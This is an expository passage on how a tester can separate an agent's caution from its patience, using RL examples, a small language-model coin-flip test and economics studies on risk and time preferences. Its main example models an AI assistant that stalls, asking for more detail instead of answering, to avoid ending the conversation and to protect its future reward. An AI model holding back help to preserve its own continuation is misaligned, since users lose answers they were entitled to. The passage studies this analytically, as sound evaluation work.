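In the paper's main example, the agent is an AI assistant and the budget is the user's remaining patience. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, for a mean of 7. An in-depth answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 otherwise, for a mean of 4.5.

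If the budget is 10 and this is the last round, the assistant loses only 10 in either bad outcome, so the moderate answer is worth 8 and the in-depth one 9. Now suppose the assistant will earn a further guaranteed amount V if the conversation continues past this round.

| Situation | Asking | Moderate answer | In-depth answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin possible, V = 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | in-depth |
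| Ruin possible, V = 100 | 101 | 98 | 104 | in-depth |
| Ruin possible, V = 200 | 201 | 188 | 199 | asks |
| Ruin impossible, V = 200 | 201 | 207 | 204.5 | moderate |

When V is above 160, the assistant gives up 8 in expected reward now to avoid a 5% chance of losing everything that follows. This is deferral, because the assistant refuses for the sake of a later reward. But if the 200 arrives one step later and γ is below 0.8, it is worth less than 160 now, so the assistant gives the in-depth answer.

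Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the best plan for many budgets and numbers of rounds, with later rewards that also depend on the budget. With few rounds left, the assistant gives the in-depth answer. With many rounds left and a low budget, it asks for more detail and builds up patience slowly. Above a budget of 20, it eventually settles on the moderate answer. The assistant stops giving the risky answer only in long conversations, with the threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Under the simplified V, the threshold would be much lower, but that V leaves out that a good answer adds 10 to the budget, while asking adds only 1.

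The paper proves more general versions of these results. If the budget is small and one action is always the most likely to keep the agent going, the agent picks that action when its survival advantage is large enough compared with the value of continuing. Near the end, an agent with a small enough budget picks the action with the best possible gains and ignores the size of the losses. With a large enough budget, it picks the action with the highest mean. The model assumes one resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent, so a trained agent may follow these patterns only roughly.

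A small test with five language models gave some support. Each model started with a budget of $1 and, in each round, could take a sure $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10. In a three-round game, flipping first leads to an expected final budget of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar. In a ten-round game, taking the dollar is better. Three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flipped in the short game and took the dollar in the long one. When told to answer quickly, they took the dollar in the short game too. The other two models, which did not use extended reasoning, also took the dollar in the short game.

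Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this only as a qualitative illustration. Correct choices sometimes came from incorrect reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro capped the loss at the budget in the short game, but in the long game it counted the full $10 loss in the last round.

### Removing the threat of ruin

The tester can check whether the risk of ruin explains a refusal by letting the budget go below zero without ending the episode, while still counting every loss in full. The assistant in the table then switches from asking to giving the moderate answer. If the tester cannot change the rules, a large enough starting budget has the same effect. With five rounds left and a worst loss of 100 per round, a budget above 500 makes ruin impossible.

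An assistant that maximises CVaR at level 0.1, by contrast, asks for more detail in all four rows of the table, because its objective penalises the bad outcomes of the other answers whether or not those outcomes end the conversation.

Removing the later rounds also stops the risk-neutral assistant from asking, but it then recklessly gives the in-depth answer, so this check should be run in a simulation. Raising the penalty for the worst outcome from 100 to 1,000 would not help, because the assistant would still lose only its budget of 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to prevent such an outcome has to reward an alternative that cannot lead to it. If an agent's choice changes when a tester raises the penalty far beyond the agent's budget, the agent is not treating its losses as capped.

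### When both explanations are true

The two kinds of removal have different effects depending on why the agent waits or refuses.

| Reason for waiting or refusing | After removing the future risk | After removing the later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on unpredictable steps | stops | stops |
| Saving for an uncertain income | stops | stops |
| Protecting later rewards from ruin | stops | stops |
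| Patience for a larger, sure reward | continues | stops |
| Aversion to the spread of the gamble on offer | continues | continues |

The table assumes that the agent has relearned its plan after each change and that its behaviour has only one cause. In practice, caution and concern for the future can act together, as in the coin-flip choice. The person with logarithmic utility saves only if γ is above 0.75 and the later income is uncertain. The assistant asks for more detail only if a bad answer could end the conversation and it values the later rewards enough.

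A person can also save for more than one reason at once. Suppose the person with logarithmic utility has 100 now and an even chance of 40 or 120 later, and does not discount. The person does best to save 18.2. If the tester first removes the uncertainty by making the later income a sure 80, the person still saves 10 to make up for the lower income, so uncertainty accounts for the other 8.2. If the tester instead first raises the mean to 100 and keeps the same spread, with an even chance of 60 or 140, the person saves 7.4, all because of uncertainty. The amount due to uncertainty therefore depends on which change the tester makes first.

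## Running the timing test with the spread controlled

A tester who controls only the offers can also tell caution from patience by changing one feature of the choice at a time. In the coin-flip choice, an agent can flip a coin now for 100 or 0, or wait three steps for a sure 60. Two different agents choose to wait. The patient agent is risk-neutral with γ = 0.95, and the CVaR agent maximises CVaR at level 0.5 with γ = 0.8.

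### Removing the spread

The first step replaces the coin with its mean, so the agent chooses between a sure 50 now and a sure 60 at step three. The patient agent still waits, because the later reward is worth 51.4 to it. The CVaR agent takes the 50, because the 60 is worth only 30.7 to it and the immediate option no longer has a bad outcome.

This choice shows only whether γ is above or below 0.941. To measure γ, the tester varies the immediate amount until the agent switches. If the agent waits when the immediate offer is 30 but takes 32, then 60γ³ lies between 30 and 32, so γ is between 0.794 and 0.811.

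We can learn more about an agent's patience from a single choice if we offer it more options. In Pathworld, a test environment built by Fedus and colleagues, the agent picks one of several paths. The first leads to a reward of 1 after one step, the second to 2 after four steps, the third to 3 after nine, and so on. They used it to study an unknown risk of dying on the way, but without that risk, the agent's choice of path measures its patience. An agent picks the second path if γ is between 0.794 and 0.922, and the third if γ is between 0.922 and 0.960.

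Each option should contain only one payment. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can take 10 now or receive 0, then 50, then −50. Agents with γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 choose the sequence. Less patient agents take the 10 because they discount the 50 too heavily, and more patient agents take it because the later loss nearly cancels the gain. The choice therefore can't distinguish an agent with γ = 0.2 from one with γ = 0.95.

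The later payment must also be certain to arrive. If the episode has a 5% chance of ending at each step, the 60 is worth only 44.1 to the patient agent, so it takes the 50, as an agent with a γ of 0.90 would.

### Removing the delay

Next, the tester offers a choice between the original coin flip and a sure 45, both paid now. The sure amount is 45 rather than 50 to avoid a tie for risk-neutral agents. The patient agent flips, because the coin is worth 50 to it. The CVaR agent takes the 45, and would take any positive amount. The tester finds the coin's certainty equivalent, c, by lowering the sure amount until the agent switches to the coin.

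The tester can now use the two measurements to predict the original choice. The agent should wait if 60γ³ is greater than c. If it doesn't, something else is affecting the choice, such as a deadline or a penalty that applies in only one of the situations.

The measurements also show agents that wait only because they have both traits, such as the one described earlier with γ = 0.9 and CVaR at level 0.8. Like the much more cautious CVaR agent, it takes the sure 50 over the later 60 and the sure 45 over the coin. But its switching points are 43.7 for the delayed 60 and 37.5 for the coin, compared with 30.7 and 0 for the CVaR agent.

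### Removing everything after the choice

An agent may decline a gamble to protect something later in the episode. To rule this out, the tester offers a choice between nothing and an even chance of 100 or −20, and ends the episode as soon as the agent has chosen. Declining earns no reward now or later, so patience within the episode cannot explain it. The patient agent takes the gamble because its mean is 40, but the CVaR agent values it at −20 and declines.

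The possible loss is necessary because, with the original payoffs of 100 or 0, the CVaR agent would value both playing and passing at 0, so its choice would depend on how it breaks ties.

With a loss of 20, the test detects only fairly strong caution, because an agent that maximises CVaR at any level above 0.6 still plays. To detect milder caution, the tester can raise the loss until the agent declines. An agent at level 0.8 declines once the loss exceeds 60, and a risk-neutral agent declines once it exceeds 100.

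### Moving the gamble to a later date

The tester can also vary the date of the gamble to see whether the agent treats delayed gambles the same way as delayed sure payments. The later gamble must pay more to make up for the delay, so it is unclear what "keeping the spread fixed" means.

Suppose the agent can take an even chance of 90 or 10 now, which has a mean of 50. Two later gambles both have a mean of 60. The first adds 10 to each payoff, which keeps the standard deviation at 40. The second multiplies each payoff by 1.2, which raises the standard deviation to 48.

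| Gamble | Standard deviation | Value to the patient agent | Value to the CVaR agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 10 now | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 or 20 at step three | 40 | 51.4 | 10.24 |
| 108 or 12 at step three | 48 | 51.4 | 6.14 |

With the standard deviation fixed, both agents wait, and the CVaR agent looks patient. It counts only the worse payoff, which has doubled from 10 to 20, and this increase slightly outweighs the discounting. An observer who thought the equal standard deviations had controlled for risk would conclude that the agent's γ was above 0.941.

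Scaling the payoffs removes this error. Multiplying every payoff by 1.2 also multiplies the CVaR by 1.2, so an agent with a positive CVaR waits only if 1.2γ³ is greater than 1, which again requires γ above 0.941. At that threshold, discounting turns 108 and 12 back into 90 and 10, so the two options give the same distribution of returns. With a higher γ, waiting is better whichever way the coin lands.

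Scaling a gamble doesn't change its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is 0.8 for both the immediate gamble and the scaled one. In *Predicting Risk Sensitivity in Humans and Lower Animals*, Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) found that this ratio predicted the choices of foraging birds and insects far better than variance did. It also closely predicted people's choices when they learned about the options by repeated sampling, which is how reinforcement learning agents usually learn. However, in *On the Coefficient of Variation as a Measure of Risk Sensitivity*, Cox and Sadiraj object that the ratio fails as a standard for how one ought to choose. An agent that simply minimised it would prefer a sure 1 to the gamble for 90 or 10.

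For the timing test, the tester has to keep the probabilities the same and multiply every payoff by the same number. Matching the ratio alone is not enough. The coin paying 108 or 12 and a gamble that pays 76 with probability 0.9 and −84 otherwise both have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 48. But at level 0.5 the coin's CVaR is 12 and the gamble's is 44, so the CVaR agent would wait for the gamble.

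The payoffs should also all be positive. If the agent must choose between a gamble for 100 or −20 now and a gamble for 120 or −24 at step three, the CVaR agent waits because discounting shrinks the later loss from 24 to 12.3. Even with positive payoffs, scaling can fail for an agent that maximises the mean minus λ times the variance, because it may prefer smaller payoffs. With λ = 0.02 and γ = 0.8, this agent values a gamble for 90 or 10 now at 18 and a gamble for 108 or 12 at step three at 18.6, so it waits. With γ = 0.95, it values the later gamble at only 17.6 and doesn't wait.

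Finally, each payoff should arrive all at once, because splitting it into instalments can keep an agent from responding to the gamble's full spread. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) compares having to pay $1,000 today for certain with a 4.75% chance of having to pay $1,000 a day for 20 days. The second is slightly cheaper on average, but a cautious person might well prefer the first. An agent that applies a utility function to each day's payment separately and adds up the results never does, because it doesn't take into account that the payments could total $20,000.

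### When the agent uses entropic risk

Unlike CVaR, entropic risk does not grow in proportion to a gamble's payoffs. With β = 0.1, the gamble that pays 90 or 10 is worth 16.9. Raising both payoffs by 20%, to 108 and 12, raises its value by only 12%, to 18.9.

Whether this disturbs the test depends on where the agent applies the risk measure. If it applies entropic risk to the discounted return of the whole episode, it still switches at γ = 0.941, because the two options have the same distribution of discounted returns there. But some agents apply entropic risk at every step, as in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026). Such an agent values the later gamble at 18.9 and then discounts that value. It waits only if 18.9γ³ is greater than 16.9, which requires γ above 0.963. If its γ is 0.95, it takes the gamble now and looks less patient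 than it is.

One way to avoid this is to flip the coin at once, show the agent the result and pay at step three. The agent then discounts the payoffs before applying the risk measure, so the threshold returns to 0.941. With γ = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the step-by-step agent waits if the coin flip happens now but not if it happens at step three. A difference between these choices suggests that the agent measures risk step by step.

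The other way is to put the same gamble in both options, so that they differ only in the sure payment. Whichever option it picks, the agent flips a coin now for 90 or 10, and it also receives either a sure 50 now or a sure 60 at step three. According to the summary of risk measures in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026), entropic risk is translation-invariant, meaning that adding a sure amount raises the value by exactly that amount. The gamble therefore adds 16.9 to both options and cancels out, so the agent should choose as it did between the two sure payments alone. If it doesn't, its patience may depend on how much reward it already has, as in the earlier example of saving with logarithmic utility.

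Moving both options later by the same number of steps gives another check. In an example from Osogami, a person must accept either a 30% chance of paying $1,000 in one year or a 10% chance of paying $2,000 in two years. The annual discount factor is 0.92 and the person is averse to entropic risk. Today, the person prefers the two-year option because its risk-adjusted cost is $367, compared with $373 for the one-year option. Just before the first year ends, having learned nothing new about either payment, the person prefers the one-year option because its risk-adjusted cost is now about $415, compared with about $425 for the two-year option.

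A tester could mistake this reversal for hyperbolic discounting. But hyperbolic discounting can also reverse choices between sure payments, whereas entropic risk with exponential discounting cannot. CVaR with exponential discounting reverses neither risky choices nor sure ones, because multiplying both options by the same factor preserves their order. Moghimi and colleagues call this property indifference to scaling, and note that a weighted average of the mean and CVaR has it but entropic risk and mean minus variance do not.

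### What each agent should choose

The following table gives predictions for five agents that all wait in the original coin-flip choice. The patient and CVaR agents are the same as before, and the other three have γ = 0.8.

The entropic agent applies entropic risk with β = 0.1 to the return of the whole episode. The pessimistic agent is risk-neutral but has seen few coin flips, and subtracts 20 from the value of any gamble. The ruin-avoiding agent is also risk-neutral. It must have at least 10 after step three to continue, and continuing is worth a further 50 at the time of the choice.

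| Choice | Patient | CVaR | Entropic | Pessimistic | Ruin-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin for 100 or 0 now, or 60 at step three | waits | waits | waits | waits | waits |
| Sure 50 now, or 60 at step three | waits | takes 50 | takes 50 | takes 50 | takes 50 |
| Coin for 100 or 0, or sure 45, both now | flips | takes 45 | takes 45 | takes 45 | takes 45 |
| The same, but the episode then ends | flips | takes 45 | takes 45 | takes 45 | flips |
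| 100 or −20, or nothing; the episode then ends | plays | passes | passes | plays | plays |
| Coin for 1 or 0, or sure 0.45; the episode then ends | flips | takes 0.45 | flips | takes 0.45 | flips |
| 90 or 10 now, or 100 or 20 at step three | waits | waits | waits | acts now | acts now |
| 90 or 10 now, or 108 or 12 at step three | waits | acts now | acts now | acts now | acts now |

Only the patient agent prefers the later 60 to a sure 50. The ruin-avoiding agent starts choosing the coin flip once the episode ends at the choice, because it then has no future to protect. Small stakes separate the CVaR agent from the entropic one. The coin for 1 or 0 is worth 0.49 to the entropic agent, close to the coin's mean, but still nothing to the CVaR agent.

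The pessimistic agent is harder to identify, because its choices depend on the size of its penalty. If it subtracted more than 40, it would also pass up the gamble for 100 or −20. A fixed penalty also distorts the test with scaled payoffs. If the agent subtracts 20 from a gamble before discounting it, the immediate option is worth 30 and the later one is worth 40γ³, so the threshold for waiting falls from γ = 0.941 to γ = 0.909. To confirm pessimism, the tester should add records of the gamble to the training data, as described earlier.

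Even then, some responses to ignorance look exactly like aversion to spread. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent that applies entropic risk to both kinds of uncertainty acts as if the average of its estimated probabilities were the true probability. If its estimates of a coin's chance of heads average one half, it values a single flip of that coin the same as a flip of a fair coin. More data changes the agent's choice only if it changes that average.

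### Calibrating the test on known agents

These predictions assume that each agent does exactly what its objective requires. Trained agents often don't, so the tester should first run the same offers on agents with known settings. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) show why this check is needed in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their training rule is a small change to ordinary value learning. To make an agent risk-averse, the rule lowers the agent's estimate more after a bad surprise than it raises the estimate after a good surprise of the same size.

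The test used five agents trained on a game of twenty rounds. In each round, the agent chose between an option with a fixed reward and one whose reward varied with a standard deviation of about 0.71. The fixed reward and the mean of the risky one changed from game to game, so the agents had to learn them during play. All five had γ = 0.95. In the notation used here, their risk coefficients β were 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. A negative β makes an agent seek risk.

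Because the rewards were normally distributed, entropic risk here equals the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ = β/2. The most risk-averse agent should therefore accept a fixed reward up to 0.25 below the risky option's mean, and the risk-neutral agent should accept no reduction. In the last round, the agents' switching points mostly moved in the expected order. However, the risk-neutral agent looked slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to random exploration during training, but they could not clearly explain why the two risk-averse agents chose erratically over a wide range of offers.

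A tester should compare an unknown agent with a known risk-neutral agent trained in the same way, rather than with the theoretical ideal. If the known agent switches from the coin to the sure payment at 47 instead of the ideal 50, an unknown agent that also switches at 47 has given no evidence of risk aversion.

These five agents calibrate only the measurement of caution. In the last round no later reward remains, so γ has no effect. To calibrate the whole test, a tester needs at least four known agents, one for each combination of low or high γ with risk neutrality or risk aversion. If the test can't sort those four correctly, its result for an unknown agent isn't reliable.

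The payoffs in the calibration gambles should also have the same shape of distribution as those in the test gambles. The training rule of Delétang and colleagues matches entropic risk only for normally distributed payoffs. When they tried evenly spread payoffs, the estimates missed the correct values, although they stayed in the right order. With β = 1, the entropic value of a coin flip paying 4 or 0 is 0.68, but the rule settles at about 0.15. An agent's nominal β may therefore be a poor guide to how it will value the coin flip in the test.

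### Offers outside the agent's experience

The bandit agents trained on rewards that were mostly within a few units of zero. A coin flip that pays 100 or 0 is far outside that range, so a refusal might only reflect how their neural networks respond to unfamiliar numbers. Dividing all payoffs by 100 doesn't change what a CVaR agent should choose, but it makes an entropic agent almost risk-neutral because the stakes are so small. It is therefore best to take the stakes from the training range and compare agents only at the same stakes.

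An agent can also keep avoiding a risk after it has been removed. In another experiment by Delétang and colleagues, agents had to reach a reward without stepping into water, while a strong wind pushed them in a random direction on half of their steps. The risk-averse agent took the longest route, away from the water. With the wind off, the differences between the agents' routes became even clearer, although the water was no longer a danger. A tester who switched off the wind to remove the spread would therefore see the risk-averse agent accept a longer delay for no benefit. The tester would have to retrain the agent without wind before treating its route as evidence about its patience.

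### Noisy choices

Some agents choose partly at random, so the tester has to repeat each offer and count the choices. An agent that picks the sure payment more often is not always more cautious, as Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*. They use the standard logit model, in which an agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^utility.

One of their examples is a choice between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. With one common utility function, an agent prefers the gamble if its risk aversion is below 0.19. As risk aversion rises, the agent picks the gamble less often until risk aversion reaches 0.75, then more often again.

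The same thing happens in the choice between a sure 45 and a coin flip for 100 or 0. Under exponential utility, a sum x has utility (1 − e^(−βx))/β. With β = 0.1, the sure payment has a utility of 9.9 and the coin flip has a utility of 5.0, so the agent chooses the coin flip less than 1% of the time. With β = 1, the utilities are 1.0 and 0.5, and the agent chooses the coin flip 38% of the time. Stronger risk aversion flattens the utility curve, so the same noise has more effect.

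A choice with an obvious answer can expose this problem. When offered a sure 50 or a sure 45, both available now, the agent with β = 0.1 picks the 45 about 49% of the time, because both sums are on the flat part of its curve. If an agent often makes such mistakes, the tester shouldn't treat the frequency of its other choices as a measure of caution. Where possible, the tester should make the agent always pick its highest-valued option.

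Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem disappears if the noise affects the degree of risk aversion instead of the utilities. They find the same flaw in models of choices about delay, but it matters less there because it usually arises only when payments are very distant. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models: The Good and The Ugly* (2024) replies that the criticism is valid but may hold these models to too high a standard.

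Noise can also make an agent seem cautious. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021) argues that people may refuse small gambles because they process the amounts imprecisely, not because they dislike risk. The tester can check for a similar effect by running the same test on an agent that is known to be risk-neutral and has the same network and training.

### Agents that lose track of the delay

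The test of patience works only if the agent registers how long each option takes. *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, a review, argues that animals often don't fully account for the pause after a reward, so common tests may greatly overstate their impatience. In *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine*, monkeys chose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. At every pause length tested, they behaved as if the pause was shorter than it was. The evidence is mixed, since eight rats in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* did respond when the pause after a reward rose from 3 to 12 seconds.

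An agent that takes the test repeatedly can make the same mistake. Suppose it tries to maximize reward per step over many trials, and every trial lasts four steps whichever option it picks. Taking the 50 yields 12.5 per step and waiting for the 60 yields 15, so it should wait. But if it counts only half of the three idle steps that follow the 50, it estimates that option at 20 per step and takes it. A tester would wrongly conclude that the agent is impatient, even though it doesn't discount at all. Varying only the idle time after the reward shows whether the agent takes that time into account.

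The opposite error can occur in an agent without memory. If every step of the wait looks the same, its critic can learn only one value for all of them. Suppose a reward of 60 is thirty steps away and γ is 0.8. The reward should be worth 0.07, but a critic that learns from single steps and weights them equally values it at 7.1. The agent would turn down a guaranteed reward of 5 to wait for it, and a tester would infer that γ was above 0.92. Including a countdown in the agent's observations prevents this.

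The tester can also make the delay very long. A patient agent with γ = 0.95 takes the sure 50 if the 60 is 30 steps away, because the delayed 60 is worth only 12.9. If an agent still waits when the delay is 300 steps, it either hardly discounts or isn't registering the delay.

### Waiting for information

A risk-neutral agent may postpone a gamble if it can learn something useful by waiting. Suppose a fair coin pays 100 on heads and −20 on tails. The agent can play now, or wait two steps, see how the coin will land and then decide whether to play. Playing now is worth 40. If the agent waits, it plays only when the coin will land on heads, so waiting is worth 50γ². That is 45.1 for an agent with γ = 0.95, which waits, and 32 for an agent with γ = 0.8, which plays at once.

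That is deferral, but a tester could mistake it for caution because the agent avoids a loss. To tell the difference, the tester withholds the result until after the agent has played. Waiting two steps is then worth only 36.1 to the agent with γ = 0.95, so it plays immediately. An agent that still puts the gamble off has another reason, such as a penalty on variance.

Some agents also value information for its own sake. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares agents that receive extra credit for reducing their uncertainty with planners that seek only reward. With γ = 0.9, both kinds made about six observations before acting in a diagnosis task and about two in a bandit task. With γ = 0.99, the success rate of the agents that valued information was 7 percentage points higher than the planners' in the diagnosis task and 22 points higher in the bandit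 task. The extra credit made a difference only when the agents were patient enough to plan several observations ahead.

An agent can also look less risk-averse than it is when it is gathering information. Early in a repeated test, it may flip the coin to find out what the coin pays, even if it would prefer the sure payment once it knew. The last round of the twenty-round game avoids this problem because the agent has no later rounds in which to use what it learns.

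## Estimating risk aversion and discounting together

The timing test can show that an agent is somewhat cautious and somewhat patient, but a developer may need to know how cautious and how patient. The tester then has to estimate the discount factor γ and the degree of risk aversion together, because an error in one estimate distorts the other. Economists had this problem first, when measuring how steeply people discount future money.

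### Curved utility and exaggerated impatience

If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, people avoid gambles, but this curvature also affects how they choose between sure payments at different times. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure 45 now and a sure 60 three steps later, and γ is their discount factor per step. If utility is proportional to money, γ³ = 45/60 and γ ≈ 0.909. If the utility of x is √x, γ³ = √45/√60 and γ ≈ 0.953. The extra 15 adds less utility in the second case, so less impatience is needed to explain the indifference.

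*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) measured risk aversion and discounting in the same Danish adults. It estimated the curvature of utility from choices between gambles and used it to correct the discount rates from choices between dates. The participants were generally risk-averse, so the corrected rates were significantly lower than those in earlier studies. The main results also held under hyperbolic discounting.

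*On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk* (Cheung, 2013), a replication with 81 students in Australia, shows how large the correction can be. The students filled in price lists, which are tables of either-or choices. In one list, option A paid 16 or 13 Australian dollars and option B paid 31 or 1. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person switches to B at 50%, and a person with the curvature that Cheung estimated for the group switches at 70%. Other lists offered $20 in one week or a larger sum, from $21 to $30, in four weeks.

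Without the correction, the students' discount rate came out at 115% a year, which means that a payment a year away counts for less than half as much as one today. Allowing for curvature reduced it to 39%. The two figures fit a simple formula. If the value of x is x^a, an analyst who ignores the curvature will find

1 + apparent rate = (1 + true rate)^(1/a)

Cheung's estimate of a was 0.43, and 1.39 to the power 1/0.43 is about 2.15, or a rate of 115%.

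The same correction can introduce an error with a trained agent. The formula assumes that people value each payment separately and then add up the values. An agent may instead discount and add up its rewards first, then apply a utility function to the total. Between two sure payments, such an agent picks the one with the larger discounted amount, however curved its utility is. With γ = 0.8, it is indifferent between 30.7 now and 60 at step three, and a tester can calculate γ directly from those amounts. A tester who corrected for square-root utility would wrongly report a γ of 0.894. Before applying the correction, the tester therefore has to find out whether the agent values rewards one at a time or as a total.

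### Splitting tokens between two dates

The correction also assumes that the curvature people show in gambles applies to sure payments. *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2012) casts doubt on this, using a method from a companion paper, *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* (2012), which estimates discounting and curvature from a single kind of task.

Eighty students each made 84 decisions. In each decision, a student divided 100 tokens between a payment in one week and another four or eight weeks after that. A token was worth 20 cents at the later date and between 14 and 20 cents at the earlier one. In some decisions, both payments were certain. In others, each payment had its own chance of being made, decided by rolls of a ten-sided die as soon as the student had finished all the decisions.

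Standard theory makes a precise prediction here. Let x be the earlier payment, which arrives with probability p, and y the later one, which arrives with probability q. If v is utility, with v(0) = 0, and D is the weight on the later date, the split is worth

p × v(x) + D × q × v(y)

Halving both probabilities halves the whole expression, so the best split stays the same. The students should have divided their tokens the same way whether both payments were certain or each had a 50% chance.

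Students divided their tokens very differently when payments were certain than when each had a 50% chance of being paid. They put all the tokens on one date in 81% of decisions with certain payments, but in only 26% of those with 50% chances. When waiting earned no interest, they gave the earlier payment more tokens under certainty than under risk, and when interest was high they gave it fewer. 85% of the students departed from the prediction that the two divisions would match, on average in 11 of 14 comparisons.

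The prediction also failed when only one payment was certain. When the earlier payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance, students put about 15 percentage points more of their budget on the earlier payment than they did when the chances were 50% and 40%. When the later payment was the certain one, they shifted 16 points of their budget towards it. When neither payment was certain, the standard model predicted the average splits well.

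Andreoni and Sprenger concluded that people have a direct preference for certainty. They suggested that this could explain some apparent impatience, since only a payment made today is certain.

### One lottery or two

In a comment on *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, Cheung (2015) offered a different explanation. Separate die rolls decided whether each of the two payments was made, so students could spread their risk by splitting their tokens between the two dates. A student who did so had a 25% chance of getting nothing from the tokens, compared with 50% for a student who put them all on one date.

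With price lists, which don't allow splitting, the effect disappeared. The estimated discount rate was 39.1% a year when payments were certain and 38.8% when every payment had a 50% chance.

That result is weaker support for the standard theory than it may seem. Anyone who prefers the later payment when both are certain should also prefer a 50% chance of it to a 50% chance of the earlier one, almost whatever their attitude to risk. A tester can therefore give both payments in an either-or choice the same probability without distorting the measurement of patience, provided that a single draw settles them at once. One exception is an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 or below, which assigns no value to either gamble.

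Cheung also repeated the token experiment with 63 students and added a condition in which a single lottery determined both payments. The first two columns of figures show the average number of tokens allocated to the earlier date when the later date was five weeks after it. The last column covers all decisions.

| Payments | Earlier tokens, no interest | Earlier tokens, 25% interest | Decisions with all tokens on one date |
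|---|---|---|---|
| Both certain | 84.0 | 12.4 | 72% |
| 50% chance each, two lotteries | 60.8 | 35.7 | 17% |
| 50% chance, one lottery for both | 74.3 | 24.0 | 51% |

The average difference from the certain condition was 29.65 tokens with two lotteries and 14.75 with one. Spreading risk therefore explains about half the effect. The rest has no agreed explanation, though a referee suggested that some students may have wrongly believed splitting still helped with a single lottery.

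The choice of statistical model mattered too. When Cheung fitted the average splits, curvature differed significantly between all three conditions. With a model of the whole distribution of choices, it did not differ significantly between certainty and a single lottery. But that model could account for the many decisions at both extremes only if utility curved upwards, so that each extra dollar was worth more to the students than the last, which few economists would accept.

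Epper and Fehr-Duda (2015), in another comment on the same paper, showed that people will also spread their tokens if they weight outcomes by rank and care about the combined risk of the two payments. CVaR is one such weighting, so a cautious agent can do the same. Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at level 0.6 with γ = 0.8, and can divide 100 tokens between now and step three. A token pays 1 now or 1.2 later, and discounting reduces the 1.2 to 0.61.

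| Payments | Tokens for now | Tokens for step three |
|---|---|---|
| Both certain | 100 | 0 |
| One coin decides both | 100 | 0 |
| A separate coin decides each | 38 | 62 |

With separate coins, the agent does best by making the two discounted payments equal, at about 38 each. The worst 60% of outcomes then include 25 percentage points that pay zero and 35 that pay about 38, for a CVaR of 22.2. If the agent puts everything on the present, they include 50 points that pay zero and 10 that pay 100, for a CVaR of 16.7.

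An observer who saw only the last row would think the agent was patient, although it saves most of its tokens purely to spread the risk. A risk-neutral agent with γ = 0.8 would allocate all 100 tokens to the present in every row, and one with γ = 0.95 would save all 100.

To measure patience, the tester should therefore use one random draw to decide every payment in a choice. Running the two-coin version as well helps to show how the agent values rewards. An agent that applies a utility function to each reward separately splits its tokens the same way with one coin or two, so a difference suggests that it measures risk on the total.

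Risks can also cancel out across the questions in a test. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.5 assigns no value to a single coin flip that pays 100 or 0. But if one episode contains twenty such flips and the agent doesn't discount, accepting all of them has a CVaR of 824, or about 41 per flip. A tester who put twenty questions in one episode would therefore find the agent much less cautious than one who gave each question its own episode.

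### Separate parameters for risk and time

Much of this trouble comes from using one utility function for both the dislike of risk and the wish for even spending, as in the earlier saving example. Duffie and Epstein (1992) object to this feature of the standard model. Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, developed preferences that can separate the two. These preferences are recursive, which means that the value of a plan today depends on today's reward and on the value of the plan tomorrow. Leaving out a scaling factor, a common version is

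value today = (reward^s + γ × m^s)^(1/s)

where m is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value V:

m = (E[V^a])^(1/a)

The parameter a sets the agent's attitude to risk. The agent is risk-neutral at a = 1 and more risk-averse at lower values. The parameter s sets its willingness to shift reward over time. At s = 1 the agent is indifferent to how unevenly its rewards arrive, and at lower values it prefers an even stream. The standard model is the special case a = s.

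Gambles that pay out at a single date reveal a. An even chance of 50 or 150 has a certainty equivalent of 93.3 if a is 0.5 and 75 if a is −1, whatever s is. Sure payments reveal γ and s, but comparing two single payments can't separate them. The person who was indifferent between 45 now and 60 at step three could have s = 1 and γ = 0.909, or s = 0.5 and γ = 0.953.

To tell these apart, the tester can offer two streams of sure payments. One pays 100 now and 100 at step three, and the other pays 40 now and 190 at step three. The uneven stream is better when s = 1 and γ = 0.909 (182.5 against 175), but the even stream is better when s = 0.5 and γ = 0.953.

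An agent that maximises the CVaR or entropic risk of its return adds up its discounted rewards, so it behaves as if s were 1 when all rewards are certain. The tester then has only two numbers to estimate. If the tester doesn't know what the developers trained the agent to maximise, they need to estimate s as well.

There is some evidence that people need all three. Miao and Zhong (2015), in a further comment on *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, gave participants a wider range of risk conditions. Their choices supported separating risk attitude from willingness to shift consumption over time, and did not support a preference for certainty.

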